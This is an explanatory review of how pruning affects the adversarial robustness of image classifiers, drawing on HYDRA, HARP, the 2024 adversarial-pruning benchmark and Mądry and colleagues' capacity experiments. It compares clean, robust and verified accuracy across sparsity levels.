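# How many parameters robust learning needs, and why robustness collapses in extremely sparse networks

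## What do robustness, pruning and parameter count mean here?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Pruning is the removal of weights from a neural network, usually to save memory and computing time. Engineers who put a classifier into a car or a phone may want both. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) found 26 published methods that aim to provide both. The two goals conflict because robust networks tend to be large, and a network that loses nearly all of its weights tends to lose most of its robustness.

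Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images. Such a network takes a picture's pixel values as a list of d numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Nearly all of its p parameters are weights, the adjustable numbers inside the layers. Much of the evidence comes from two small datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of handwritten digits, with d = 784. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, with d = 3,072. ImageNet, with more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is the usual large-scale test.

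### Attacks, defences and three kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies because of a small, deliberately chosen perturbation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to two independent groups. Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks with malicious perturbations, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the phenomenon. The perturbation can be too small to see. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem.

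The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm, which is a way of measuring size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each pixel value move by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values in an image by 8 moves it a Euclidean distance of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A budget that is tiny for each pixel can therefore be fairly large in ℓ2, which matters later because most experiments use ℓ∞ and the main theorem uses ℓ2.

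To find a damaging perturbation, the attacker maximises the loss, the number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x_t, y)) )

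Here θ denotes the weights, y the correct label, and Π a projection that moves the picture back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

Adversarial training uses these attacks as a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds, for each picture x, the perturbation δ that increases the loss the most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures, averaged over the data (E). In practice, PGD approximates the inner part. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps when training on CIFAR-10. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so training minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial training therefore offers no guarantee.

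Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within the budget. Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and its robust accuracy at the same budget was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Each robust figure is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower it. Researchers now prefer AutoAttack, which Piras and colleagues describe as a parameter-free ensemble of four attacks that typically improves on PGD alone.

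Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the prediction is proved to be correct and to stay the same under every perturbation within the budget. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Exact verification is NP-complete for standard networks and therefore slow, so faster methods use incomplete proofs and miss some inputs that are in fact safe. A network that gives every input the same label scores 10% on CIFAR-10, and attacks can't lower that score because no perturbation changes the network's output. A robust accuracy near this 10%, called the constant-class level, may mean that the network has learned nothing.

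### Smoothness and the size of a safe perturbation

The theory replaces robustness with smoothness, which is easier to handle mathematically. The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, so that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant L limits how steeply a classifier's score can change with its input. Suppose a two-class classifier predicts "cat" whenever its score is above a threshold, and the score at x exceeds that threshold by a margin m. A perturbation δ can lower the score by at most L‖δ‖, so the label stays the same if δ is shorter than m/L. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used this relation in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* to certify the robustness of even large networks with little computation.

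With a margin of 0.6 and L = 2, no perturbation shorter than 0.3 changes the label, so an attacker with a budget of 0.25 must fail. If L is 4 with the same margin, the guaranteed radius shrinks to 0.15, which no longer covers that attacker. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the radius unchanged, because it multiplies both the margin and L by ten. When there are more than two classes, m becomes the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, and a perturbation can lower one while raising the other. The guaranteed radius is then m/(√2·L) in the ℓ2 norm and m/(2L) in the ℓ∞ norm, with L measured in the matching norm. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the margin and L alone.

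A classifier with a large Lipschitz constant L can still be robust, because L is the steepest slope of its score anywhere, and that slope may occur far from all the data. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with one class at −1 and the other at +1. Let the score be −1 everywhere to the left of −0.01, rise in a straight line to +1 at 0.01, and stay there. The slope in the middle is 100, so the guaranteed radius at the point +1 is 1/100. But the label changes only at 0, a full unit away, which is a hundred times the guaranteed radius.

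Here the smoother score f(x) = x, which has slope 1, would do the same job and certify the whole unit. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, proved more generally that if the slopes near a finite set of points are small enough to certify them, some function has a global Lipschitz constant that certifies the same points. They add that training may not find this function. So a theorem that L must be large suggests a robustness problem, but establishing that problem requires a separate argument that the steep places lie where an attacker can use them.

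L is also hard to measure. The usual shortcut multiplies upper bounds on each layer's constant, which can give a result far above the true value. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) gives the example of |x|. Its slope never exceeds 1, but the shortcut gives at least 2 in the ℓ∞ norm, however the network is built.

The same authors showed that if points of different classes always lie more than c apart, there is a function with Lipschitz constant 2/c that labels every point correctly under any perturbation shorter than c/2. On CIFAR-10 they found 95% of samples at least 0.392 from the nearest example of another class in the ℓ∞ norm, which allows a perturbation radius of 0.196, about six times the common limit of 8/255. Their function looks up the nearest stored examples, so it has to keep the whole dataset, and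 they expect it to do poorly on new pictures. How large a network must be to represent a useful robust function remains open.

### What pruning removes

Pruning permanently sets chosen weights to zero. The choice is recorded in a mask, a list with a zero for each pruned weight and a one for each remaining weight. The network multiplies its weights by the mask before it runs. Sparsity is the share of zeros in the mask, so a network with p weights and sparsity s keeps p(1 − s) of them. ResNet-18, a standard image network, has 11.7 million weights in the version trained on ImageNet in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari, 2020). At 95% sparsity, 585,000 would remain, and at 99%, 117,000. Extreme sparsity here means roughly 95% or more.

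There are far too many masks of the right size to try them all and keep the one with the lowest loss, so practical methods rank the weights by some score. Magnitude pruning, the simplest method and a very common one, keeps every weight whose absolute value reaches a threshold and removes the rest. It assumes that the smallest weights have the least influence on the output (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023, *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*). The rule doesn't take attacks into account, so it could in principle remove weights that matter little on clean images but a great deal on perturbed ones.

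The usual procedure is to train a large network (the dense parent), apply the mask, and then fine-tune, which means training the remaining weights further while the mask stays fixed. To make the sparse network robust, people normally use adversarial training both before and after pruning. Pruning can happen in one step or over several rounds, with fine-tuning in each round. Some methods choose the mask before training or keep changing it during training.

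Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. The layers keep their shape, with the removed weights set to zero, so the network runs faster only with special software or hardware. Structured pruning removes whole units, most often filters. A filter is a small block of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image to produce one output channel. Removing filters leaves an ordinary dense network with narrower layers, which runs faster on any computer. Two networks that have each lost 99% of their weights can therefore have very different structures.

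### What "capacity" can mean

Researchers often explain the loss of robustness by a lack of capacity, and they use that word for different things.

Parameter count most plainly means the number of nonzero weights. Sparsity measures this number directly, and the theorems on robustness and size are about parameter counts.

Network size can also be measured by width, which is the number of hidden units in a fully connected layer or output channels in a convolutional layer. Width and weight count normally rise together, but Golubeva and colleagues used random masks to vary width while keeping the number of weights fixed. One of their MNIST networks has a single hidden layer. When it is dense, each hidden unit has 784 incoming weights and 10 outgoing ones, so five units give 3,970 weights. Spreading the same 3,970 weights over 640 units makes the network 128 times as wide, with about six weights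 per unit. It then has 0.8% of the weights of a dense network of that width.

Capacity can also mean the set of functions that training can reach. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a network's representational capacity, which is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights, from its effective capacity, which is the set that a given training procedure can reach on a given dataset. The procedure includes the optimiser, the learning rate and the length of training. Switching from ordinary to adversarial training can therefore change a network's effective capacity without adding or removing connections. A sparse network may well have a robust setting of its weights that gradient descent never finds, and its final accuracy alone would not show whether such a setting exists.

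### Fitting labels that are wrong

The best-known theorem on robustness and parameter count applies to networks that fit noise in their training labels. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, but flips one label in ten at random. Someone who recognises every animal but cannot tell which labels are wrong minimises the squared error by answering +0.8 for each cat and −0.8 for each dog. The 900 correct labels then contribute an error of 0.04 each and the 100 wrong ones 3.24 each, for an average of 0.36. This average is the noise level σ², the part of the labels' variance that cannot be predicted from the inputs. A network whose training error is clearly below 0.36 has begun to fit the annotator's mistakes. A network with zero training error has fitted all of them, which is called interpolation.

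Fitting mislabelled examples can make a function steep. If two pictures of cats are 0.5 apart and a labelling mistake gives one +1 and the other −1, a function that fits both labels has to change by 2 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant L is at least 4. The function also can't preserve both labels under every perturbation of length 0.25, because such a perturbation can move either picture to the midpoint between them, which can have only one label. A function that doesn't fit the mistaken label avoids both problems.

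Large networks can fit wrong labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every CIFAR-10 training picture a random label, and a network with 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% training accuracy, with test accuracy at chance. When they corrupted only some of the labels, the networks again fitted all of them. The same paper gives a construction that fits any labels on n points in d dimensions with 2n + d parameters, or 103,072 for CIFAR-10. That is slightly fewer than the 117,000 weights left in a ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, so the number of weights need not prevent a network of that size from memorising the training set. However, the construction isn't guaranteed to be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smooth interpolation takes about d times more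 parameters than interpolation alone, under conditions on the data and the network.

### The question

Robustness may collapse at extreme sparsity because too few parameters remain. In that case, no function that a network of that size can represent both fits the data and stays smooth, so neither a better mask nor longer training can help. Alternatively, pruning may have made the layers too narrow, cut the paths from input to output, or kept the wrong weights, or training may have stopped before reaching a robust solution that the sparse network could represent. In any of these cases, the lost robustness could be recovered without changing the number of weights. Experiments that hold that number fixed and change something else are the most direct way to tell the explanations apart.

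## Does robust accuracy fall before clean accuracy as a network is pruned?

Pruning 99% of the weights from an adversarially trained image classifier usually removes a larger share of its robust accuracy than of its clean accuracy. In percentage points, the two losses are often similar, and the loss in clean accuracy is sometimes larger. Some networks trained for verified robustness lose more clean accuracy than robust accuracy by both measures.

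### The HYDRA measurements

*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared magnitude pruning with a new method, also called HYDRA. Both start from the same dense network, adversarially trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Magnitude pruning then removes the smallest weights, whereas HYDRA uses gradient descent to choose which weights to keep. It gives each weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight itself, and holds the weights fixed during the search. At each step, it runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights, attacks this sparse network with PGD, and adjusts all the scores, including those of the absent weights, to lower the loss on the perturbed images. After 20 epochs, it permanently removes the lowest-scoring weights and fine-tunes the rest with adversarial training.

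Training on CIFAR-10 used perturbations of up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 500,000 extra images with machine-generated labels. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, each from a different random starting point, and an image counted as robust only if every attempt failed. Both methods removed the same share of weights from every layer, because the search might otherwise have removed weights mostly from the fully connected layers.

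The table gives the results for VGG16, a plain stack of convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. This version has 15.3 million parameters, so about 153,000 remain at 99% sparsity. Each cell gives the clean figure first, then the robust one. The last column gives the share of accuracy lost, calculated after subtracting from every score the 10% that a network would get by always predicting the same class.

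| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | Points lost | Share of dense score lost | Share lost above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 82.7 / 51.9 | | | |
| Magnitude, 90% sparse | 78.8 / 47.7 | 3.9 / 4.2 | 5% / 8% | 5% / 10% |
| Magnitude, 95% sparse | 76.7 / 45.2 | 6.0 / 6.7 | 7% / 13% | 8% / 16% |
| Magnitude, 99% sparse | 63.2 / 34.1 | 19.5 / 17.8 | 24% / 34% | 27% / 42% |
| HYDRA, 90% sparse | 80.5 / 49.5 | 2.2 / 2.4 | 3% / 5% | 3% / 6% |
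| HYDRA, 95% sparse | 78.9 / 48.7 | 3.8 / 3.2 | 5% / 6% | 5% / 8% |
| HYDRA, 99% sparse | 73.2 / 41.7 | 9.5 / 10.2 | 11% / 20% | 13% / 24% |

Measured in percentage points, neither accuracy consistently falls first. Under magnitude pruning, robust accuracy falls slightly more than clean accuracy at 90% and 95% sparsity, but clean accuracy falls more at 99%. Under HYDRA, clean accuracy falls more at 95% and robust accuracy falls more at 99%. The two drops differ by less than two points in each of these cases.

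Robust accuracy loses a larger share of its dense score than clean accuracy does in every row, because it started at only 51.9%, so each point lost is a larger share. The difference widens after subtracting 10 points from every score, since a network can get 10% without learning anything, by always predicting the same class. But 10% isn't a floor for robust accuracy, because an attacker can reduce it to zero even for a network that does distinguish between pictures.

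Part of any fall in robust accuracy comes from the fall in clean accuracy, since a network can't be robust on a picture it gets wrong even without an attack. The dense VGG16 withstands the attack on 62.8% of the pictures it classifies correctly (51.9 divided by 82.7). After magnitude pruning to 99% sparsity, that proportion is 54.0%. If it had stayed at 62.8%, robust accuracy would have fallen to 39.7% instead of 34.1%. So about 12 of the 17.8 lost points come from the loss of clean accuracy, and fewer than 6 come from weaker resistance on the pictures the network still classifies correctly. For HYDRA, about 6 points come from lost clean accuracy and about 4 from weaker resistance. By this calculation, much of the collapse is a general loss of the ability to classify, and an explanation that applies only to robustness would leave most of it unexplained.

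### Other networks and ImageNet

WideResNet-28-4, a network with 6.1 million parameters and shortcut connections between layers, shows the opposite pattern under magnitude pruning, with robust accuracy falling by more points than clean accuracy. At 99% sparsity, its robust accuracy falls by 21.1 points, from 57.2% to 36.1%, and its clean accuracy by 19.0 points, from 85.6% to 66.6%.

On ImageNet, Sehwag and colleagues tested ResNet50 (25.5 million parameters) with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The dense network scored 60.2% clean and 32.0% robust accuracy. At 99% sparsity, the network pruned with HYDRA scored 31.5% and 13.0%, and the one pruned by magnitude scored 24.8% and 9.8%. The HYDRA network lost 28.7 points of clean accuracy (48% of the dense score) and 19.0 points of robust accuracy (59%). Always predicting one of the 1,000 classes would score only about 0.1%, so subtracting that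 baseline barely changes these percentages.

The same paper also reports results for versions of VGG4, a small network with 460,000 parameters, that were sparse from the start rather than pruned from a dense one. At 75% sparsity, the adversarially trained network reached 74% of the dense network's robust accuracy at 8/255, and 79% at the easier budget of 2/255. The corresponding figure for clean accuracy was 92%, but it comes from networks trained without adversarial examples. This suggests that missing weights hurt robust learning more than ordinary learning, as a capacity explanation would predict. Because the robust and clean figures come from networks trained on different tasks, the experiment doesn't show which accuracy a single network loses first.

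Sparsity is a poor measure of a network's size, because VGG4 at 75% sparsity has about 115,000 weights, fewer than VGG16 has at 99%. In larger networks, robust accuracy declined more slowly as sparsity increased, though still faster than clean accuracy. WideResNet-28-10, which is wider than the network above, lost only 0.3 points of robust accuracy when HYDRA removed 90% of its weights.

### Verified training: a case where clean accuracy loses more

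CROWN-IBP is a method for training networks whose robustness can be proved. For each unit, it computes an interval that contains every value the unit could take under any perturbation within the budget. It then trains the network to give the right answer even in the worst case these intervals allow. Sehwag and colleagues applied it to CNN-large, a convolutional network with 2.46 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255.

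HYDRA kept verified accuracy between 45.9% and 46.1% from 10% to 90% sparsity, compared with 45.5% in the dense network. In another set of results from the same paper, verified accuracy was 47.0% at 90% sparsity, 46.2% at 95% and 39.4% at 99%. Clean accuracy was 58.0% in the dense network and 59.1%, 57.8% and 47.7% at those three sparsities. Both accuracies therefore stayed close to their dense scores up to 95% sparsity and then fell. At 99%, clean accuracy had lost 18% of its dense score and verified accuracy 13%. With magnitude pruning, the losses at 99% were 26% for clean accuracy and 24% for verified accuracy.

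Sehwag and colleagues interpret the small early gains as better generalisation, but pruning may also simply narrow the intervals used to verify the network. In a fully connected or convolutional layer, the width of a unit's interval is the sum of its input intervals' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of the connecting weight, so setting a weight to zero removes a term from the sum. Pruning can therefore make a network easier to verify, and verified accuracy may rise while true robust accuracy stays the same or falls.

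The dense CNN-large was also far less accurate than the dense VGG16, which had a clean accuracy of 82.7%. The two networks differ in architecture, size, training method and budget, so the contrast can't be attributed to verified training alone. Verified training also doesn't always prevent collapse. MixTrain, another method based on proofs, left a smaller network with 10.0% clean and verified accuracy after magnitude pruning to 99% sparsity. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, both convolutional networks ended at 19.6% on both measures at 99% sparsity, whichever mask they used. A network would get the same scores by giving every picture the same digit.

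### How a weak attack makes a sparse network look robust

PGD overstates robustness when the gradient of the loss is a poor guide to which input changes would raise the loss, a problem called gradient masking. PGD leaves a pixel unchanged if its gradient is zero and moves it the wrong way if its gradient is misleading. Pruning might cause gradient masking by leaving some units inactive for most inputs. If masking is worse in a sparse network than in its dense parent, comparing their accuracy under PGD will understate how much robustness pruning removed.

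Spiking neural networks show how large the error can be. At each time step, a unit sends a pulse only if its input reaches a threshold. Its output therefore jumps from zero to one, and the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Gradient descent can't use such a function directly, so both training and attacks substitute an invented slope, called a surrogate gradient. An attacker who chooses it badly gets poor directions for changing the input.

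Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, attacked a spiking VGG16 at 90% sparsity with many surrogates. Its clean accuracy was 89.5%. Against the one-step FGSM attack at 8/255, it scored:

- 88.8% when the attacker treated each unit's output as equal to its input, so that the attack seemed to do almost nothing;
- 54.8% with the surrogate used in training, the usual choice in earlier studies;
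- 41.1% when the attacker could try every surrogate in the collection on each picture and needed only one to succeed.

Stronger multi-step attacks with the same collection lowered the score to 26.1% (PGD) and 21.1% (a version of PGD that sets its own step size), with the weights unchanged throughout.

PGD overstates robustness less in ordinary networks, which have usable gradients. Sehwag and colleagues checked their VGG16 results with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients. Robust accuracy fell from 51.9% under PGD to 48.3% under AutoAttack for the dense network, and from 48.7% to 44.8% for the HYDRA network at 95% sparsity. The gap between the two networks barely changed, from 3.2 to 3.5 points, so PGD had not hidden a special weakness in the sparse one.

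Few researchers had made such checks. Of the 26 methods in the 2024 benchmark of Piras and colleagues, only nine had been tested with AutoAttack by their inventors, partly because some of the methods are older than the attack. Three had been tested using PGD with fewer than ten steps. The benchmark team ran the 11 implementations it could use and tested 168 pruned networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. Where the team could compare its results with published PGD figures on CIFAR-10, the latter were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher. For TwinRep, a method that shrinks weights during training before pruning them, the team measured a robust accuracy of 42.9% on a ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, compared with a published 49.3%. That gap is larger than most of the losses in the VGG16 table at 90% and 95% sparsity, so small differences between papers that used different attacks mean little.

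### What the 2024 benchmark found

Piras and colleagues used the same attack and budget throughout, so they could compare sparse networks more fairly with the dense networks they were pruned from. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 and the five methods that prune after training, again with clean accuracy first.

| Method | Dense accuracy (%) | Accuracy at 99% sparsity (%) | Share of dense score lost |
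|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.3 / 49.5 | 83.1 / 45.5 | none / 8% |
| HYDRA | 79.3 / 46.9 | 72.2 / 38.8 | 9% / 17% |
| RADMM | 79.1 / 44.4 | 71.2 / 37.2 | 10% / 16% |
| MAD | 80.3 / 43.5 | 58.9 / 29.3 | 27% / 33% |
| PwoA | 81.3 / 49.5 | 76.3 / 29.0 | 6% / 41% |

Here, every method lost a larger share of its robust accuracy than of its clean accuracy. On VGG16, four of the five did. The exception was MAD, which lost 43% of its clean accuracy and 36% of its robust accuracy, but Piras and colleagues had trouble reproducing that method's published results. Measured in percentage points, clean accuracy fell more in five of the ten comparisons and robust accuracy fell more in the other five.

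HARP and PwoA, which started from the same dense network, are the most informative pair. HARP works like HYDRA but also learns how many weights to remove from each layer. At 99% sparsity, its clean accuracy was nearly two points above the dense network's and its robust accuracy was four points below, so robust accuracy did fall first. PwoA fine-tunes the sparse network to match the dense network's outputs, without using adversarial examples. It lost five points of clean accuracy and more than 20 points of robust accuracy. The two sparse networks have the same number of weights, so sparsity alone can't explain why PwoA lost 41% of the dense network's robust accuracy and HARP lost 8%.

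The HYDRA figures from 2020 reflect what magnitude pruning and one learned mask could preserve at that time, and the benchmark shows that HARP has since preserved considerably more on CIFAR-10. The benchmark's scores aren't directly comparable with the 2020 figures, because Piras and colleagues trained HYDRA without the 500,000 extra images and used a stronger attack. On ImageNet, even HARP preserved little at 99% sparsity, where its ResNet50 had a robust accuracy of 12.6%, compared with 23.4% at 90% sparsity.

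The ranking of pruning methods at a perturbation size of 8/255 doesn't hold at other sizes. Piras and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against perturbation size for the three leading methods. HARP was the most robust against small perturbations and HYDRA against large ones, while FlyingBird, which prunes and regrows weights during training, typically led in a narrow range around 8/255.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

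Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, tested a refinement of HYDRA and HARP that makes the choice of mask less sensitive to small changes in the importance scores. On CIFAR-10, the refinement typically added about one point of robust accuracy. Their results for the unmodified methods include one of the clearest cases of robust accuracy falling while clean accuracy barely changes. As the sparsity of a ResNet-18 pruned with HYDRA increased from 80% to 99%, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.6% to 36.1%, while its clean accuracy went from 80.7% to 80.5%.

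In the 2024 benchmark, the network at 99% sparsity had a clean accuracy of 72.2% and a robust accuracy of 38.8%. The 2025 network had higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, although the pruning method, architecture, dataset and attack were the same. Adversarial training often lets researchers choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness, and a sparse network can strike a different balance from the network it was pruned from. Which accuracy falls first therefore depends partly on how fine-tuning balances the two.

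The 2025 ImageNet results resemble the earlier ones. From 80% to 99% sparsity, HARP lost 53% of its clean accuracy and 61% of its robust accuracy. On SVHN, the results were too erratic to show which accuracy falls first. The robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-4 pruned with HYDRA was 36.3% at 90% sparsity, 44.0% at 95% and 31.2% at 99%.

Piras and colleagues also pruned a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them through attention. They believed this was the first adversarial pruning of such a network. With HYDRA on CIFAR-10, increasing sparsity from 20% to 50% lowered clean accuracy from 63.9% to 63.0% and robust accuracy from 26.5% to 24.7%. Relative to their values at 20% sparsity, clean accuracy fell by about 1% and robust accuracy by about 7%. Convolutional networks show the same pattern, but the losses here are small and 50% is far from extreme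 sparsity.

Moderate pruning may do no harm. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026), clean accuracy was stable and adversarial accuracy fairly stable up to 80% sparsity after retraining. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that networks at 80% sparsity outperformed dense ones under attack at nearly every strength. However, that method is designed to improve accuracy on unfamiliar styles of picture, so its dense baseline may have had little robustness to lose. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) found that the performance of networks controlling simulated robots rose and then fell under attack as sparsity increased. Performance improved until about 40% sparsity for one robot and collapsed past 50% for another, so sparsity that is harmless for an image classifier can severely harm a network trained for another task.

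The size of the perturbation matters as much as the pruning method. Schmolli and colleagues also tested non-spiking VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD at three perturbation budgets, with a training budget of 2/255. For each score, the table shows the drop from the dense network to 99% sparsity, as a share of the dense score.

| VGG16 at 99% sparsity | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
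| Dense score, for comparison | 93.1% | 82.2% | 63.9% | 25.2% |
| Lost with magnitude pruning | 23% | 38% | 51% | 67% |
| Lost with HYDRA's scores, equal sparsity per layer | 9% | 17% | 26% | 43% |
| Lost with HARP's scores, learned sparsity per layer | 1% | 3% | 6% | 13% |

With all three masks, the share of robust accuracy lost grows with the perturbation budget. The HARP network loses almost none at 2/255, while the magnitude-pruned network loses most of it at 8/255. The loss in percentage points, however, can shrink as the budget grows. Magnitude pruning lowers robust accuracy by 32.5 points at 4/255 but by only 17.0 at 8/255, where the dense network's robust accuracy was just 25.2%.

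The spiking versions kept their accuracy up to about 70% sparsity and then declined in the same way. The dense spiking network had 92.0% clean accuracy and 27.9% robust accuracy against PGD at 8/255 with the full collection of surrogates. At 99% sparsity, the network with HARP's mask scored 85.2% clean and 22.9% robust, while the magnitude-pruned network scored 44.9% and 9.2%. That last robust accuracy is slightly lower than a network would get by giving every picture the same label.

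## Does adversarial training need larger dense networks?

Researchers can test whether robustness requires many parameters by adding parameters to a dense network, without pruning anything. Adversarially trained networks usually become more robust as they grow, and very small ones can fail to learn anything. Above a few million parameters, though, the gains are modest, and changing the training data or procedure often helps more than making the network several times larger.

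### The capacity experiment of 2017

Mądry and colleagues trained networks of several sizes separately on unmodified images, FGSM examples and PGD examples. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a fully connected layer with 64 units. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers, up to 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units. Doubling both the inputs and the outputs of a layer quadruples its weights, so the largest network had more than 200 times as many weights as the smallest. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

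The smallest networks could learn to classify MNIST digits accurately from unmodified images, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a network with little capacity has to sacrifice accuracy on clean images to gain any robustness, and giving a constant answer is the extreme case. Bubeck and Sellke later compared the size at which these networks became robust with the size their law predicts. The MNIST experiment doesn't rule out that the small networks had robust weights that training failed to find.

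To explain why robustness should take more capacity, Mądry and colleagues drew two classes of points that a straight line can separate. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can move each point anywhere inside a small square around it. The straight line cuts through some squares, so some perturbed points can end up on the wrong side. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend a lot, so a network needs more capacity to represent it.

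On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard ResNet with a version ten times as wide. The last column of the table gives the loss on the training images, attacked the same way as during training.

| Trained on | Network | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Unmodified images | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
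| FGSM examples | Standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM examples | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| PGD examples | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD examples | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

Width alone gave almost no protection against PGD when the networks were trained on unmodified images. When they were trained on FGSM examples, PGD fooled both the narrower and the wider network on every image. These networks scored higher on FGSM examples than on clean images, because FGSM produces such a restricted set of perturbations that a network can learn to recognise them.

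Under PGD training, the wide network fitted the attacked training images far better than the standard network did. The standard network's loss of 1.11 means that it typically gave the correct label a probability of about 33%, while the wide network's loss of 0.0218 means about 98%. This better fit supports the argument about complicated boundaries. On test images, however, robust accuracy rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. The wide network resisted nearly every attack on the training images but still failed on more than half of the attacked test images, so its remaining weakness was poor generalisation rather than a lack of capacity to fit the training set.

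Clean accuracy rose by 7.9 points, much more than robust accuracy. The standard network withstood the attack on 55% of the test pictures it classified correctly (43.7 divided by 79.4), and the wide network on 52%. By this measure, the wide network was slightly less resistant, and its robust accuracy was higher only because it classified more clean pictures correctly.

Width helped more against an attacker who couldn't see the network's weights. In the first version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues computed PGD examples on one network and tested them on a separately trained copy. After PGD training, accuracy under this attack was 57.7% for the standard network and 64.2% for the wide one.

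They also examined the weights of a robust MNIST network with layers of 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units, the same sizes as in the largest network in the capacity experiment. It had 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% robust accuracy against their strongest attack. The network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of these had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter sets every pixel below a threshold to zero, so if a pixel is below the threshold by more than the attacker's budget, the attacker can't change the filter's output for that pixel. The second layer's weights were also relatively sparse. Adversarial training had therefore produced a partly sparse solution inside a large network. The unused filters may have made that solution easier to find.

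### Deeper and wider networks

Mądry and colleagues varied the width of their networks, and later work varied the depth. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNets with 152 to 638 layers on ImageNet, using only adversarial images. They tested the networks with a 2,000-step PGD attack that had a budget of 16/255 and tried to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class. Causing a specific mistake is harder than causing any mistake, so the scores aren't comparable with those for untargeted attacks.

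With adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 42.2% with 152 layers to 43.8% with 200, 44.6% with 338 and 46.7% with 638. With ordinary training on clean images, going from 152 to 338 layers improved clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for adversarial training.

The clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks also improved with depth, from 62.1% to 67.2%. (The paper's text gives 68.7% for the deepest network, but the full results give 67.2%.) If the deepest network had withstood the attack on the same share of its correctly classified pictures as the shallowest, its robust accuracy would have been 45.7%. So about 3.5 of the 4.5 points gained in robust accuracy came with the higher clean accuracy, and only one point came from greater resistance to the attack. Adversarial training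 seems to be a harder task in which depth improves both clean and robust accuracy, much as heavy pruning lowers both.

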